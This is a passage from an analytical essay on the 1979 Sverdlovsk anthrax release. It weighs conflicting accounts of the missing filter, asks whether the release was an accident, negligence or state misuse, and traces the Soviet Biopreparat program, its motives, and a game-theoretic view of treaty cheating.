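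Outsiders can check some of Alibek's account, and the results are mixed. The investigators' map and case counts contradict his claims that the ceramics factory was across the street from the compound and that nearly all of its night shift died within about a week. His date of Friday, 30 March is probably wrong too, which weakens his explanation that the lapse occurred because workers were anxious to get home for the weekend. These errors mostly concern events outside the plant, and his informants may have known more about what happened inside it, but the errors are a reason not to rely on his details.

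All the insider accounts place the release during a night shift, although the evidence from the victims favors the daytime. Both could be right if a day crew handed over in the late afternoon. Alibek describes a handover from an afternoon shift to a night shift, which was presumably later and fits less well.

The accounts also conflict on who knew. According to Alibek, several senior officers heard about the missing filter but nobody told the Ministry of Defense in Moscow. According to Scientific American, the leader of the night crew told the compound's commander, General V. V. Mikhaylov, who informed the ministry and received an order to keep quiet. The accounts therefore differ on whether local officers hid the accident from their own superiors or the ministry was responsible for the silence from the start.

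The more detailed accounts agree that workers removed at least one filter, the next crew did not know, and the machinery ran without it. This much is probably true, but confirming it or settling the other details would require maintenance records or a military inquiry that outsiders have never seen.

### Four meanings of "accident"

One witness argued that Sverdlovsk was not, strictly speaking, a laboratory accident. Leitenberg replied that any human error in a facility handling pathogens counts as one. Part of the trouble is that people use "accident" to mean at least four things: that nobody intended the harm, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody is to blame for it, or that somebody caused it by mistake.

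The release was an accident in the sense that it was **unintended**, which is also the sense used in the definition of accident risk. Even in the least flattering account, the night shift stopped the machinery as soon as it understood what was happening. However, only the escape was unintended, since the staff had made the spores on purpose.

The plant's designers and managers had clearly expected this kind of failure, though nobody expected a release on that particular day. They installed filters because they knew spores would get into the exhaust. The army regularly vaccinated the workers and had a rule about recording defective filters. Clogged filters were not unusual, according to Alibek and Handelman. The military had also lost control of anthrax before. In 1953 a defective reactor at its facility in Kirov leaked the bacterium into the sewers, where it persisted among rodents for years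 despite repeated disinfection.

In every version, someone who should have passed on or read a warning failed to. Alibek blames Chernyshov, though he allows that Chernyshov may simply have been overtired. If the day crew did warn the operations center, as it later claimed, the fault lies with the center or the night crew, but the day crew had an obvious motive to say so.

But it seems wrong to blame only the lowest-ranking person who made a mistake, because more senior officers had let a city's safety depend on one message getting through. At least one official in Moscow seems to have thought that the army's standards were too low. In February 1981 Alibek gave a tour of a Biopreparat laboratory to General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who by then commanded the army directorate that ran Compound 19, and to an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Lebedinsky joked about how much protective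 glass the laboratory had, and said that the army's installations managed without it. The official replied that with such precautions Lebedinsky might have avoided what happened at Sverdlovsk. This is weak evidence, because it is a single remark that Alibek recalled many years later.

The authorities never punished Chernyshov. Alibek attributes this to the awkward questions that a thorough investigation would have raised about the program, even within the Soviet government. Army personnel told Alibek that several black-market traders went to prison for selling the contaminated meat that officials blamed for the outbreak.

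"Caused by error" describes the release well, since every detailed account includes a failure of communication between shifts, but it explains less than the other descriptions do. People forget to pass on messages in every workplace, and a plant handling anthrax should be able to operate safely even when that happens.

The case against the plant's managers would be much stronger if workers had warned them about the filters beforehand, but the only source cited for such warnings doesn't support the claim. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says that workers raised concerns about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks, and cites only *Biohazard*. Alibek's chapter on the accident in that book mentions no such complaints. It describes spores that were always in the air inside the plant, filters that often clogged, and maintenance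 checks after every shift. The review appears to turn this description of working conditions into a set of warnings. Managers would still have known that filters clogged, since replacing them was part of the plant's routine.

### A normal accident or negligence?

One might object that blaming anyone, whether an officer or his commanders, misunderstands how complicated plants fail. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic argument of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, five days before the probable date of the Sverdlovsk release. A valve had stuck open while an indicator light suggested it was closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the cooling water it needed.

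Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too closely for people to pause and think. In such systems, small faults that would be harmless separately can combine into a disaster. Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident, though he thought such accidents were rare. In most accidents, he thought, a component fails and the consequences follow in a sequence that people could have predicted.

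Negligence and normal accidents call for different remedies. Training, supervision and better checks should help if the problem is negligence. If it is a normal accident, extra safeguards may make the system harder to understand and so create new ways for it to fail. Perrow advised abandoning the most dangerous systems prone to such accidents.

In Alibek's account, Sverdlovsk was not a normal accident. Workers removed a filter and switched on the machinery, and anthrax spores escaped. Anyone who worked there could have predicted that running the machinery without the filter would release them. The night manager understood the system well enough, but did not know that the filter was missing.

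The version in Scientific American fits Perrow's theory better. The plant had several filters in series, so it should have been able to tolerate the loss of one. But removing two of them also damaged the remaining protection by overloading another. The process took three hours to stop, which is a good example of tight coupling. Even in this version, though, a worker noticed the pressure change immediately and the crew knew what to do, whereas at Three Mile Island misleading instruments led the operators to make things worse.

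The system was also loosely coupled at the critical point. The machinery was off when the day crew removed the filters and stayed off until the night crew arrived, so there was time to check it. A warning tag on the controls could have prevented the release, as could a lock that kept the equipment from starting with a filter missing. Neither account mentions any such safeguard.

The evidence therefore fits negligence better, as long as the term covers the organization's failures as well as the officer's forgotten logbook entry. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* similarly attributes the seven escapes it compares to laboratory mistakes combined with weak oversight and governance.

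Alibek describes other accidents that were concealed. In the year after the release, a cart carrying containers of dried anthrax across Compound 19 hit a bump, and one container fell open. The officer in charge closed it, had his men pour disinfectant around and did not tell his superiors. Alibek himself caught tularemia, another bacterial disease, in the laboratory and hid the infection. People who conceal small accidents keep others from learning from them. Alibek did try to apply some lessons from Sverdlovsk at the plants he later ran, but he had learned them through gossip and private conversations because no one had officially told him anything.

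A defender of Perrow could reply, with some justification, that secrecy is itself a source of complexity because it keeps people from understanding the system they work in. But a theory stretched that far would cover almost any badly managed plant, and we could no longer use it to tell when better management would help.

### Two earlier escapes

The Soviet program had infected people outside its facilities before Sverdlovsk. In the 1930s Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's biological institute near Moscow, unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine. Before he had any symptoms, he traveled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people there. All three died. According to Zilinskas, the health authorities acted quickly enough to stop the disease from spreading further.

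Zilinskas dates the infection to 1937, while other accounts give 1939. Zilinskas says that Kremlin officials then decided the institute had endangered Moscow and ordered it to move to an island in a lake about 350 km to the northwest. An infection in 1939 would have come too late to explain a move in 1937.

Berlin's work was defensive. A laboratory with entirely peaceful aims could have had the same accident, which is one reason to treat accident risk as a separate category. Quarantine and better protection for staff would have reduced the danger whatever the purpose of the research.

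The second case began near Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the military tested biological weapons in the open air. In the summer of 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, passed close to the island, and a young technician on board came down with smallpox. She returned home to the port of Aralsk, where the disease spread. Health officials stopped traffic in and out of the city and vaccinated about 50,000 residents in less than two weeks.

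Zilinskas gives the year as 1972 and says the infected person passed the virus to 11 others, five of whom died. The year is probably a slip, since a 2002 study of the outbreak that he co-edited has 1971 in its title. A reconstruction in that study counts ten cases, including the technician, and three deaths. The dead were a woman and two small children, all unvaccinated. The reconstruction's figures look more reliable than Zilinskas's because they rest on individual case histories.

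The cause is less certain than the numbers. Pyotr Burgasov, who had helped write the official account of Sverdlovsk, said decades later that a smallpox test on the island had infected the technician. He said ships had orders to stay at least 40 km away and this one came within 15 km. He is not an ideal witness, since he also said everyone infected had died, although the technician and most of the other patients recovered. Some researchers think she may have caught the disease in a port where the ship had stopped.

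If Burgasov is right about the test, Aralsk was an accident in a narrower sense than Sverdlovsk, because the military released the virus deliberately and only the ship's presence was unplanned. The 40 km limit shows that the testers foresaw the danger to passing ships. But the limit protected crews only if they obeyed it, and because the program was secret, they probably did not know why it mattered.

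### What a better filter would not have changed

Describing the release as an accident is useful because it draws attention to two failures that someone could easily have fixed, the filter and the missed message. Fixing either would probably have prevented the deaths. The description does not explain why the military was making anthrax for weapons beside a large city.

When the military opened the site in 1949, it was surrounded by forest, according to Dossier Center. Over about fifteen years, Sverdlovsk expanded until it surrounded the compound. The Ministry of Defense could have moved the work elsewhere, as the Kremlin had done with the institute near Moscow after far fewer deaths. Instead, it made a deliberate decision in the 1960s to upgrade the site for large-scale production, as Scientific American recounts.

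Ignorance may have played a part. Alibek thought that most military commanders saw biological weapons as much like any others, and that Party officials knew the weapons were deadly but did not understand the particular hazards of making them. Secrecy would have made this worse, since few people senior enough to object knew the plant existed.

After the release, however, ignorance was no longer much of an excuse. Party leaders suspended production at Compound 19, but the army lobbied hard to restart it there. The leaders eventually moved production to a remote site in Kazakhstan, and by Alibek and Handelman's account, they did so mainly because Western governments were now watching Sverdlovsk.

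## Biopreparat and the case for calling the deaths a result of state misuse

The plant in Kazakhstan that took over Sverdlovsk's anthrax production belonged to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the program. The Soviet state had moved its anthrax work instead of ending it, so the deaths could be described more harshly, as the result of deliberate wrongdoing by a government. Whether that description is fair depends partly on the program's purpose.

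### The directorate and its civilian cover

The 15th Directorate ran the program within the Ministry of Defense. The General Staff set up the directorate in the early 1970s to replace an older department. According to Zilinskas, its first head was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had led the military's work on biological weapons since the 1950s. The directorate had institutes in three cities. The one in Kirov concentrated on bacteria, and the one in Zagorsk, near Moscow, on viruses. The institute in Sverdlovsk, inside Compound 19, mainly mass-produced pathogens for weapons.

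Soviet leaders created Biopreparat to apply genetic engineering, then a very new technique, to weapons. Its scientists tried to make bacteria and viruses better suited to military use than natural strains. Zilinskas says that a top-secret edict ordered Biopreparat's creation in 1971, and it began work in 1974. The Soviet Union signed the BWC between those dates, so the leadership built the organization after promising to give up biological weapons.

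Biopreparat's engineered strains had little to do with the deaths in Sverdlovsk. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet stockpile still consisted of genetically unmodified strains as late as 1990. This is consistent with the ordinary-looking strain researchers later found in the victims.

*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the whole Soviet effort as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. In *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999) count about 40 research and production facilities in Biopreparat alone, including an institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, and a virus institute called Vector in Siberia. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000, but many of them probably did not work on weapons, since it also made ordinary vaccines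 and medicines. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's (2001) Guardian obituary of a Biopreparat institute director, puts the number of scientists and technicians developing potential weapons at several thousand.

Biopreparat officially answered to the agency in charge of the Soviet microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defense paid for it, the 15th Directorate supervised it, and a lieutenant general ran it. The cover was plausible because the country had a large civilian biotechnology industry, which used microbes to make medicines and food supplements.

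Biopreparat's institutes had more than one cover story, which Soviet officials called a "legend". The first, for local residents, was that an institute did civilian research. The second, for employees who could see that this was not the whole truth, was that the work was for defense against a germ attack. Officially, only people with a special permit called F clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, about 30 of 4,200 people had this clearance. Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, one of Biopreparat's founders, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

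The state guarded this program even more closely than its nuclear weapons. Zilinskas explains that biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal, so the Soviet Union could not admit to having them.

### How outsiders found out

Western intelligence agencies suspected the military sites before they knew much about Biopreparat. A US Defense Intelligence Agency booklet from the Soviet era described Sverdlovsk as a Ministry of Defense site that had long developed and produced biological weapons, mainly anthrax.

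Much better information came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He told British officials about the network's size, its commercial disguise and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, left for the United States in 1992. He knew more of the system than the director of a single institute could, and he confirmed that it was vast.

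Both men had a reason to make their secrets sound important, because a defector's hosts value him for what he knows. Alibek later wrote for a popular audience, which gave him another. Some of his claims have not held up. He suggested that the Red Army spread tularemia among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942, but the disease had broken out naturally in the area before, and no known German or Soviet record from the time mentions an attack. He also described plans to put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a weapon.

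Other evidence supports the defectors on the main point, though. Most of the program's documents remain classified, but Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept a collection of papers, including several about biological weapons. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents some of them in translation.

In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States about Sverdlovsk and biological weapons. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had any such weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Two Central Committee staffers, one of them Katayev, complained that the diplomat responsible had "no right to disclose" information about the subject, which suggests that there was something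 to disclose.

The Stepnogorsk site, which passed out of Moscow's control when Kazakhstan became independent, provides physical evidence. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that its buildings included a chamber for testing biological munitions, which a plant that made only medicines would not need. President Yeltsin's admission in 1992 is further support.

This evidence leaves little doubt that the Soviet Union had a large offensive program that violated the BWC from the day the treaty took effect in 1975. Outsiders still know much less about the military side, which Zilinskas considers the larger and more important part, and they do not know how the military planned to use its weapons. Russia has never opened the three main military institutes to outsiders, and its government now maintains that all the Soviet work was defensive.

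### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

The transfer of Compound 19's staff and equipment after the accident is some of the best evidence of what the facility had been doing. Zilinskas writes that production moved to Stepnogorsk shortly after 1979, but Bozheyeva and colleagues write that construction of the new plant began in 1982 and that core specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk arrived between 1984 and 1987. If Bozheyeva and colleagues' dates are right, the release disrupted the anthrax work for several years.

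The new plant stood on the open steppe, 14 km from the town of Stepnogorsk and directly behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology factory that supplied its heat and electricity and served as its cover. Alibek became the plant's director at the end of 1983. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. In 1988, nine years after the release, a team under Alibek developed what Bozheyeva and colleagues call the Soviet Union's most deadly anthrax weapon.

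The plant never ran at full capacity, because the leadership was holding it in reserve for a major war. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants in the program. He says that together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

The move also transferred the work from one organization to another, which may help explain why so many accounts confuse the two. The boundary between them mattered less inside the plant, where specialists from the ministry's institutes in Sverdlovsk and Kirov worked alongside Biopreparat's own staff, some of whom held military rank.

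Specialists from Compound 19 were chosen to help set up an anthrax weapons plant, which suggests that the compound did not make only vaccines. This is not proof, since growing anthrax takes similar skills whatever it is for. But Bozheyeva and colleagues also report that workers at the Sverdlovsk site assembled munitions for the program's biological agents, and vaccine production does not require munitions.

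### The argument for misuse

Someone who wants to attribute the deaths to misuse could argue as follows:

1. The Soviet state ran Compound 19 in order to make anthrax for weapons.
2. The BWC, which the Soviet Union had joined, prohibited this.
3. Without the weapons work, the victims would not have died.
4. The deaths therefore resulted from misuse.

The claim about the state's purpose is well supported, although the Soviet military also did real vaccine work. Scientists at the Kirov institute developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock that the Soviet Union used on a huge scale. Anthrax deaths among domestic animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960, according to Zilinskas. The same scientists developed a vaccine for people, which the Ministry of Health licensed in 1953. The same institutions often did both offensive and defensive work, so the officials who said that Compound 19 was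 developing a vaccine may have been telling part of the truth, but that would not make the rest of its work legal.

The prohibition is also clear, but it is an awkward basis for calling the deaths misuse. The first scientists arrived at the Sverdlovsk site in 1949, and the BWC took effect only on 26 March 1975. If the filter had gone missing in 1974, the same kind of work could have killed the same people without breaching a treaty in force. It would be strange to call such a release an accident before the treaty took effect and misuse afterward. The argument therefore also needs the moral claim that making weapons out of diseases is wrong whether or not a treaty forbids it. Many people would accept this, but they should then say the same about the American and British programs of earlier decades. The Soviet Union also broke its promise, which made its conduct worse.

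The misuse argument is weakest in linking the weapons work to the deaths. For it to succeed, the weapons program must have made a deadly release more likely than lawful work with anthrax would have. Showing that the victims would probably have lived if Compound 19 had never made weapons is not enough. They would also have lived if the ministry had not chosen an old infantry school in Sverdlovsk for the site, and nobody would call that choice misuse. Similarly, if a thief drives a stolen car with perfect care and hits a child who runs into the road, the child would have been safe had the thief stayed at home, but stealing the car did not make the driving more dangerous.

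The illegality of the Soviet weapons program probably contributed to the deaths. A weapons plant handles far more anthrax than a vaccine laboratory needs, so more can escape. The program's illegality was also one reason for its extreme secrecy, which shielded the plant from objections and may have led to more deaths in the first week of the outbreak, when doctors had no diagnosis. Neither point is conclusive. If the lowest estimates of the release are right, a lawful laboratory could have released as much, and the Soviet military also kept a lot of lawful work secret.

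After production moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, the state was breaking the treaty as much as before, but a similar leak on the steppe would have threatened far fewer people. If the ministry had moved production in the 1960s, the residents of Sverdlovsk would have been safe from a leak there, even though the misuse would have continued. The illegal program was therefore a cause of the deaths, but it did not make them inevitable.

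### Can a government misuse a weapon it never fires?

Whether the deaths resulted from state misuse depends on which technology we mean. The state did not attack Sverdlovsk with the finished anthrax weapon. But it was using industrial microbiology around the clock at Compound 19, for a purpose that most people would consider wrong.

The misused technology seems better described as microbiology than as biological weapons. Misuse makes most sense for a technology that also has proper uses, and the BWC recognizes none for a biological weapon. Unlike the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the BWC also prohibits producing such weapons, whether or not they are used. A definition of misuse that left out production would therefore be closer to the Protocol than to the BWC, which the Soviet Union was breaking in 1979.

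Even if production counts as misuse, Sverdlovsk differs from the standard examples of misuse. Someone who fakes a video to disrupt an election intends the disruption. The deaths in Sverdlovsk served no Soviet purpose, and they drew Western attention to a program the leadership wanted to hide.

A closer comparison is a bomb maker whose device goes off early and kills the family next door. He did not mean to hurt them, but calling their deaths only an accident seems inadequate. Similarly, in most American states, a robber who accidentally kills someone during the robbery can be guilty of murder. Critics object that this rule punishes people for bad luck. Even so, it is hard to see why the Soviet state should escape responsibility for a danger it created while doing something wrong.

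The comparison also affects which remedy we should want. Nobody would respond to the explosion by teaching bomb makers to handle explosives more safely. Similarly, better filters at Compound 19 would have protected the neighborhood but also helped an illegal program stay hidden. The misuse description is better here because the accident description implies that the plant was worth running well. For the people downwind, though, better filters were a much more realistic hope in 1979 than Soviet compliance with the treaty.

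### Patriots and the state's intentions

Many of the people who made the weapons seem to have thought they were defending their country. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas later interviewed had to attend KGB briefings. There the KGB told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may well have believed them.

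Smirnov, the first head of the 15th Directorate, does not look like a typical villain either. During the Second World War he organized the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov before the German army captured it. The soldiers traveled under almost constant bombing, in trains and trucks that were returning empty from the front. He then spent about thirty years promoting biological weapons.

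Many of these people were sincere patriots, so "malicious" describes them poorly, but misuse does not require malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it as unethical use, and people often act unethically for the sake of their country. Secrecy also weakens the appeal to defense, because a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union went to great lengths to hide its biological weapons. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only guess at the military's plans. Their guesses included spreading disease among survivors of a nuclear war and using the weapons against China's large population, neither of which could easily be called defense.

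In one sense, the state clearly had an intention of its own, separate from what its scientists believed. Leitenberg recounts that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971. For the next two decades, the state paid for laboratories, built plants and deceived other governments to carry out that decision. We hold companies responsible for policies that no single employee chose, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with governments.

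But the Soviet state was unlike a person who plans a crime, because much of the government did not know about the plan. Even people at the top received a distorted account. In May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, wrote to President Mikhail Gorbachev about the program's history. His letter was so selective that Hoffman cites it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to their president.

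It is not certain how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers his role before the letter unclear. Leitenberg is more critical, saying that Politburo discussions of the program began in November 1986 and that the documents prove Gorbachev knew about it even as he denied its existence to Western leaders. But Leitenberg agrees that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev.

This confusion is not much of an excuse, because the leadership had set up the secrecy that caused it. The state can still be responsible for the deaths even if few of its officials understood the whole program. But the confusion makes the usual remedy for misuse harder to apply, because that remedy starts with finding a culprit, and one person whose change of heart would have been enough to end the program is hard to name. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country when the expansion began, died in 1982, and the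 program outlasted him and his next two successors. Gorbachev then agreed to large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons over his Defense Ministry's objections, but he did not close the biological program. If a leader so committed to disarmament left it running, individual leaders' motives are probably only part of the explanation.

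## Rivalry, mistrust and domestic politics behind the program

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided on a massive expansion of its own program. These dates fit badly with the explanation that the program outlasted so many leaders because of an arms race. In an arms race, each of two hostile powers has a reason to keep developing a weapon for as long as the other does, whoever is in charge.

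The United States really did give up its biological weapons program. By 1972 it had destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and had begun converting its weapons laboratories to cancer research. Britain had also given up its program.

The program's beginnings do not look like an arms race either. The Soviet Union started it in 1928, when no other country except possibly France had one, according to Leitenberg's slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The founders knew from experience what disease could do to an army. Zilinskas describes a government that had just lived through enormous epidemics, including 20 to 30 million cases of typhus between 1918 and 1922, and whose soldiers had suffered badly from German gas in the First World War.

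Supporters of the structural explanation can reply that governments act on what they believe about their rivals, even if it is wrong. If Soviet leaders thought the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons, they could have believed they were in an arms race when no one was competing with them.

### Did Soviet leaders believe Nixon?

Zilinskas considers Soviet distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor. In August 1972 the Soviet Minister of Health, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation around the former American weapons laboratories and complained afterward that the visit had been superficial. A reporter for *Science* noted that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. The visit came too late to influence the expansion, which the Central Committee had approved by the end of 1971. But it shows how hard it was for the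 United States to prove that it had stopped, because an idle laboratory looks the same whether the work has ended or moved elsewhere.

The BWC's lack of inspections added to the mistrust, and the Soviet Union was partly responsible, since its diplomats had helped remove them from the British draft. A government that badly wanted to know whether its rival was cheating would have had a reason to keep inspections, although it would also have had to open its own laboratories.

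The KGB told weapons scientists in briefings that American work continued, but these briefings are weak evidence of what the leadership thought. According to the University of Maryland slides, the briefers never presented any proof. Scientists at the military institutes learned about the treaty and heard that the Americans were breaking it, while Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but left out the articles containing its main prohibitions. This looks more like an effort to keep the staff willing than a sincere warning.

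According to Zilinskas, Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American capabilities, which helped generals and the arms industry get money for projects they already wanted. Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defense. The General Staff therefore both defined the threat and decided what forces the country needed to meet it, and few outsiders could object.

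Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and GRU would have seen raw intelligence showing that the Americans really had ended their biological weapons program. If so, some of the mistrust persisted because officials who knew better found it useful to let others believe the American program continued. But no available document shows what anyone told Brezhnev, so this remains an inference from how the agencies usually behaved.

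American publications may have caused some honest misunderstanding. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers ran a lead article about hypothetical weapons that would exploit inherited differences between ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet readers may have assumed the same of America. Zilinskas has no doubt that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, saw the article. He is equally sure that Smirnov saw a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the United States of working on genetic weapons, but it appeared too late to affect the decision.

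The Soviet military also had a more general fear of falling behind. The General Staff thought that the balance of power in the early 1970s heavily favored the United States, and former Soviet planners told interviewers two decades later that their military had developed new weapons mainly in response to American ones. In genetic engineering, the Soviet Union was already well behind. The interviews did not cover biological weapons, so we have to assume that the same habits applied there. Leitenberg gives this assumption some support. He found that virtually every line of research in the expanded Soviet program followed one that had been visible before 1969 in the American program, which had since ended.

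China gave the General Staff a different reason for wanting new weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in 1969, and during this period the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. The border was 4,300 km long, and China had far more people than the Soviet Union could match along it. This would fit a common guess among the former weapons scientists that China was the intended target.

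If they were right, rivalry contributed to the program, but the rivalry was not a biological arms race. A general worried about the size of the Chinese army might want biological weapons whether or not China had any, and even a convincing American renunciation would not have reassured him.

### The American deception

The United States itself may have caused some of the Soviet suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, they began to claim falsely that the United States was keeping a covert offensive program. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

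According to Leitenberg, other parts of the US government did not know about the operation. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of it only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. The false claims reached Moscow while Soviet officials were deciding on the expansion, and Leitenberg could not establish whether the Americans sent a final message to correct them.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger suggestion from the same history, that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

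This suggestion matters because anthrax killed the people in Sverdlovsk. If it is right, American intelligence officers may have helped increase the danger to the city. But the Ministry of Defense had already decided in the 1960s to upgrade Compound 19 for large-scale production, so the claims about a covert American program could have increased the plant's output but were not the reason it existed.

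In a separate paper, Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. None of the former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists he interviewed had heard of the American messages, and the Central Committee documents he obtained do not mention them. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials believed in 1971. The interviews are better evidence, but so few people took part in the original decision that his informants may not have known about the messages.

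The two assessments are compatible because false intelligence might have persuaded officials to make more anthrax without affecting their decision to break the treaty. There is little evidence for even this smaller effect.

### Ovchinnikov and Smirnov

In Zilinskas's account, two men who had their own reasons for wanting the expansion played a large part in it. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a talented biochemist and an equally talented politician. He joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He saw that Soviet biology was falling further behind the West, and he needed a lot of money to change that.

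In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defense required the use of modern biotechnology in weapons. He modeled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist had urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989. Pasechnik knew the contents of Ovchinnikov's memorandum only from friends at the Academy.

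In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov explained his approach by saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win support for the expansion, and several said that he had no personal interest in biological weapons. The University of Maryland slides similarly describe the scientists' motive as "parochial", meaning that they were competing for research money.

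The results fit this account. The secret order that created Biopreparat also gave high priority to biotechnology for military use, and a public decree of 1974 promoted the same science in medicine, agriculture and industry. Ovchinnikov's field received money under both. A later director of his institute has praised him for persuading the country's leaders to take "biosecurity" seriously, which makes his motives sound more defensive but confirms his influence.

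In the late 1960s, some officials in the Ministry of Defense thought that Smirnov's biological weapons program had produced little of value and that a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need such weapons. Nixon's decision probably helped these critics, because the Americans had also concluded that the weapons lacked military usefulness. To save his program, Smirnov could point to genetic engineering when critics complained that it had stagnated. He could also counter the argument from Nixon's decision by claiming that the Pentagon had closed its laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies.

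Zilinskas infers that Smirnov probably made this argument, but has no record of it. The inference is plausible because Smirnov withstood his critics and went on to run a much larger program.

According to the slides, the Ministry of Defense was not enthusiastic about the decision and partly continued with its traditional methods. This suggests that the scientists did more than the generals to create demand for the new weapons. It would be a strange reaction if the military had been desperate to match an American breakthrough. Zilinskas, by contrast, thinks that probably no one on the General Staff opposed the chance to get such weapons. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since officers can accept a generously funded project without much wanting it.

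This explanation complements the one based on mistrust. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed an American threat to point to, and they could use it only because their superiors were inclined to believe in it. Soviet scientists depended on the state for nearly all their money, and the state funded weapons most readily, so another biologist in Ovchinnikov's position would have had much the same incentive. The explanation is therefore also structural, though it rests on competition inside the Soviet Union.

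### A game between two states that cannot inspect each other

Mistrust between states can create what political scientists call a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure that the steps are defensive, and the rival arms in response. Both may end up less safe than before, even if neither wanted to attack. John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is especially severe when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Telling them apart is unusually hard in biological research.

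A payoff table shows how this could lead a state to break the BWC. Suppose the Soviet Union and the United States each choose whether to comply or cheat without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better. The Soviet payoff comes first in each pair.

| | United States complies | United States cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Soviet Union cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

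In this version, both states most prefer a world without biological weapons. Cheating while the other side complies is worse, because the program costs money and the weapons are dangerous to keep. The worst outcome for either state is to comply while the other cheats.

The Soviet Union's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to American cheating. Complying gives it an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*), and cheating gives it 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Cheating is better if *p* is more than one half. A peaceful but suspicious Soviet government could therefore break the treaty only because it believed the Americans probably had. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Accurate information can solve the problem, because if each side could see that the other was complying, both would comply.

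Now suppose that a government values a secret advantage more than a world without the weapons, so that cheating alone is worth 4 instead of 2. The average payoff from cheating becomes 4 − 3*p*, against 3 − 3*p* for complying, so cheating is better by one point whatever *p* is. If both states have these preferences, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cheat although both would be better off if neither did. Trust would not prevent this, because even a Soviet government certain that the Americans had disarmed would prefer to cheat and be the only one with the weapons.

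Neither symmetrical game explains the American choice very well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States would have cheated too. In the stag hunt, it would have complied only if it thought the Soviet Union would probably do the same. But Nixon renounced the weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, and he had no way to check on the Soviet program.

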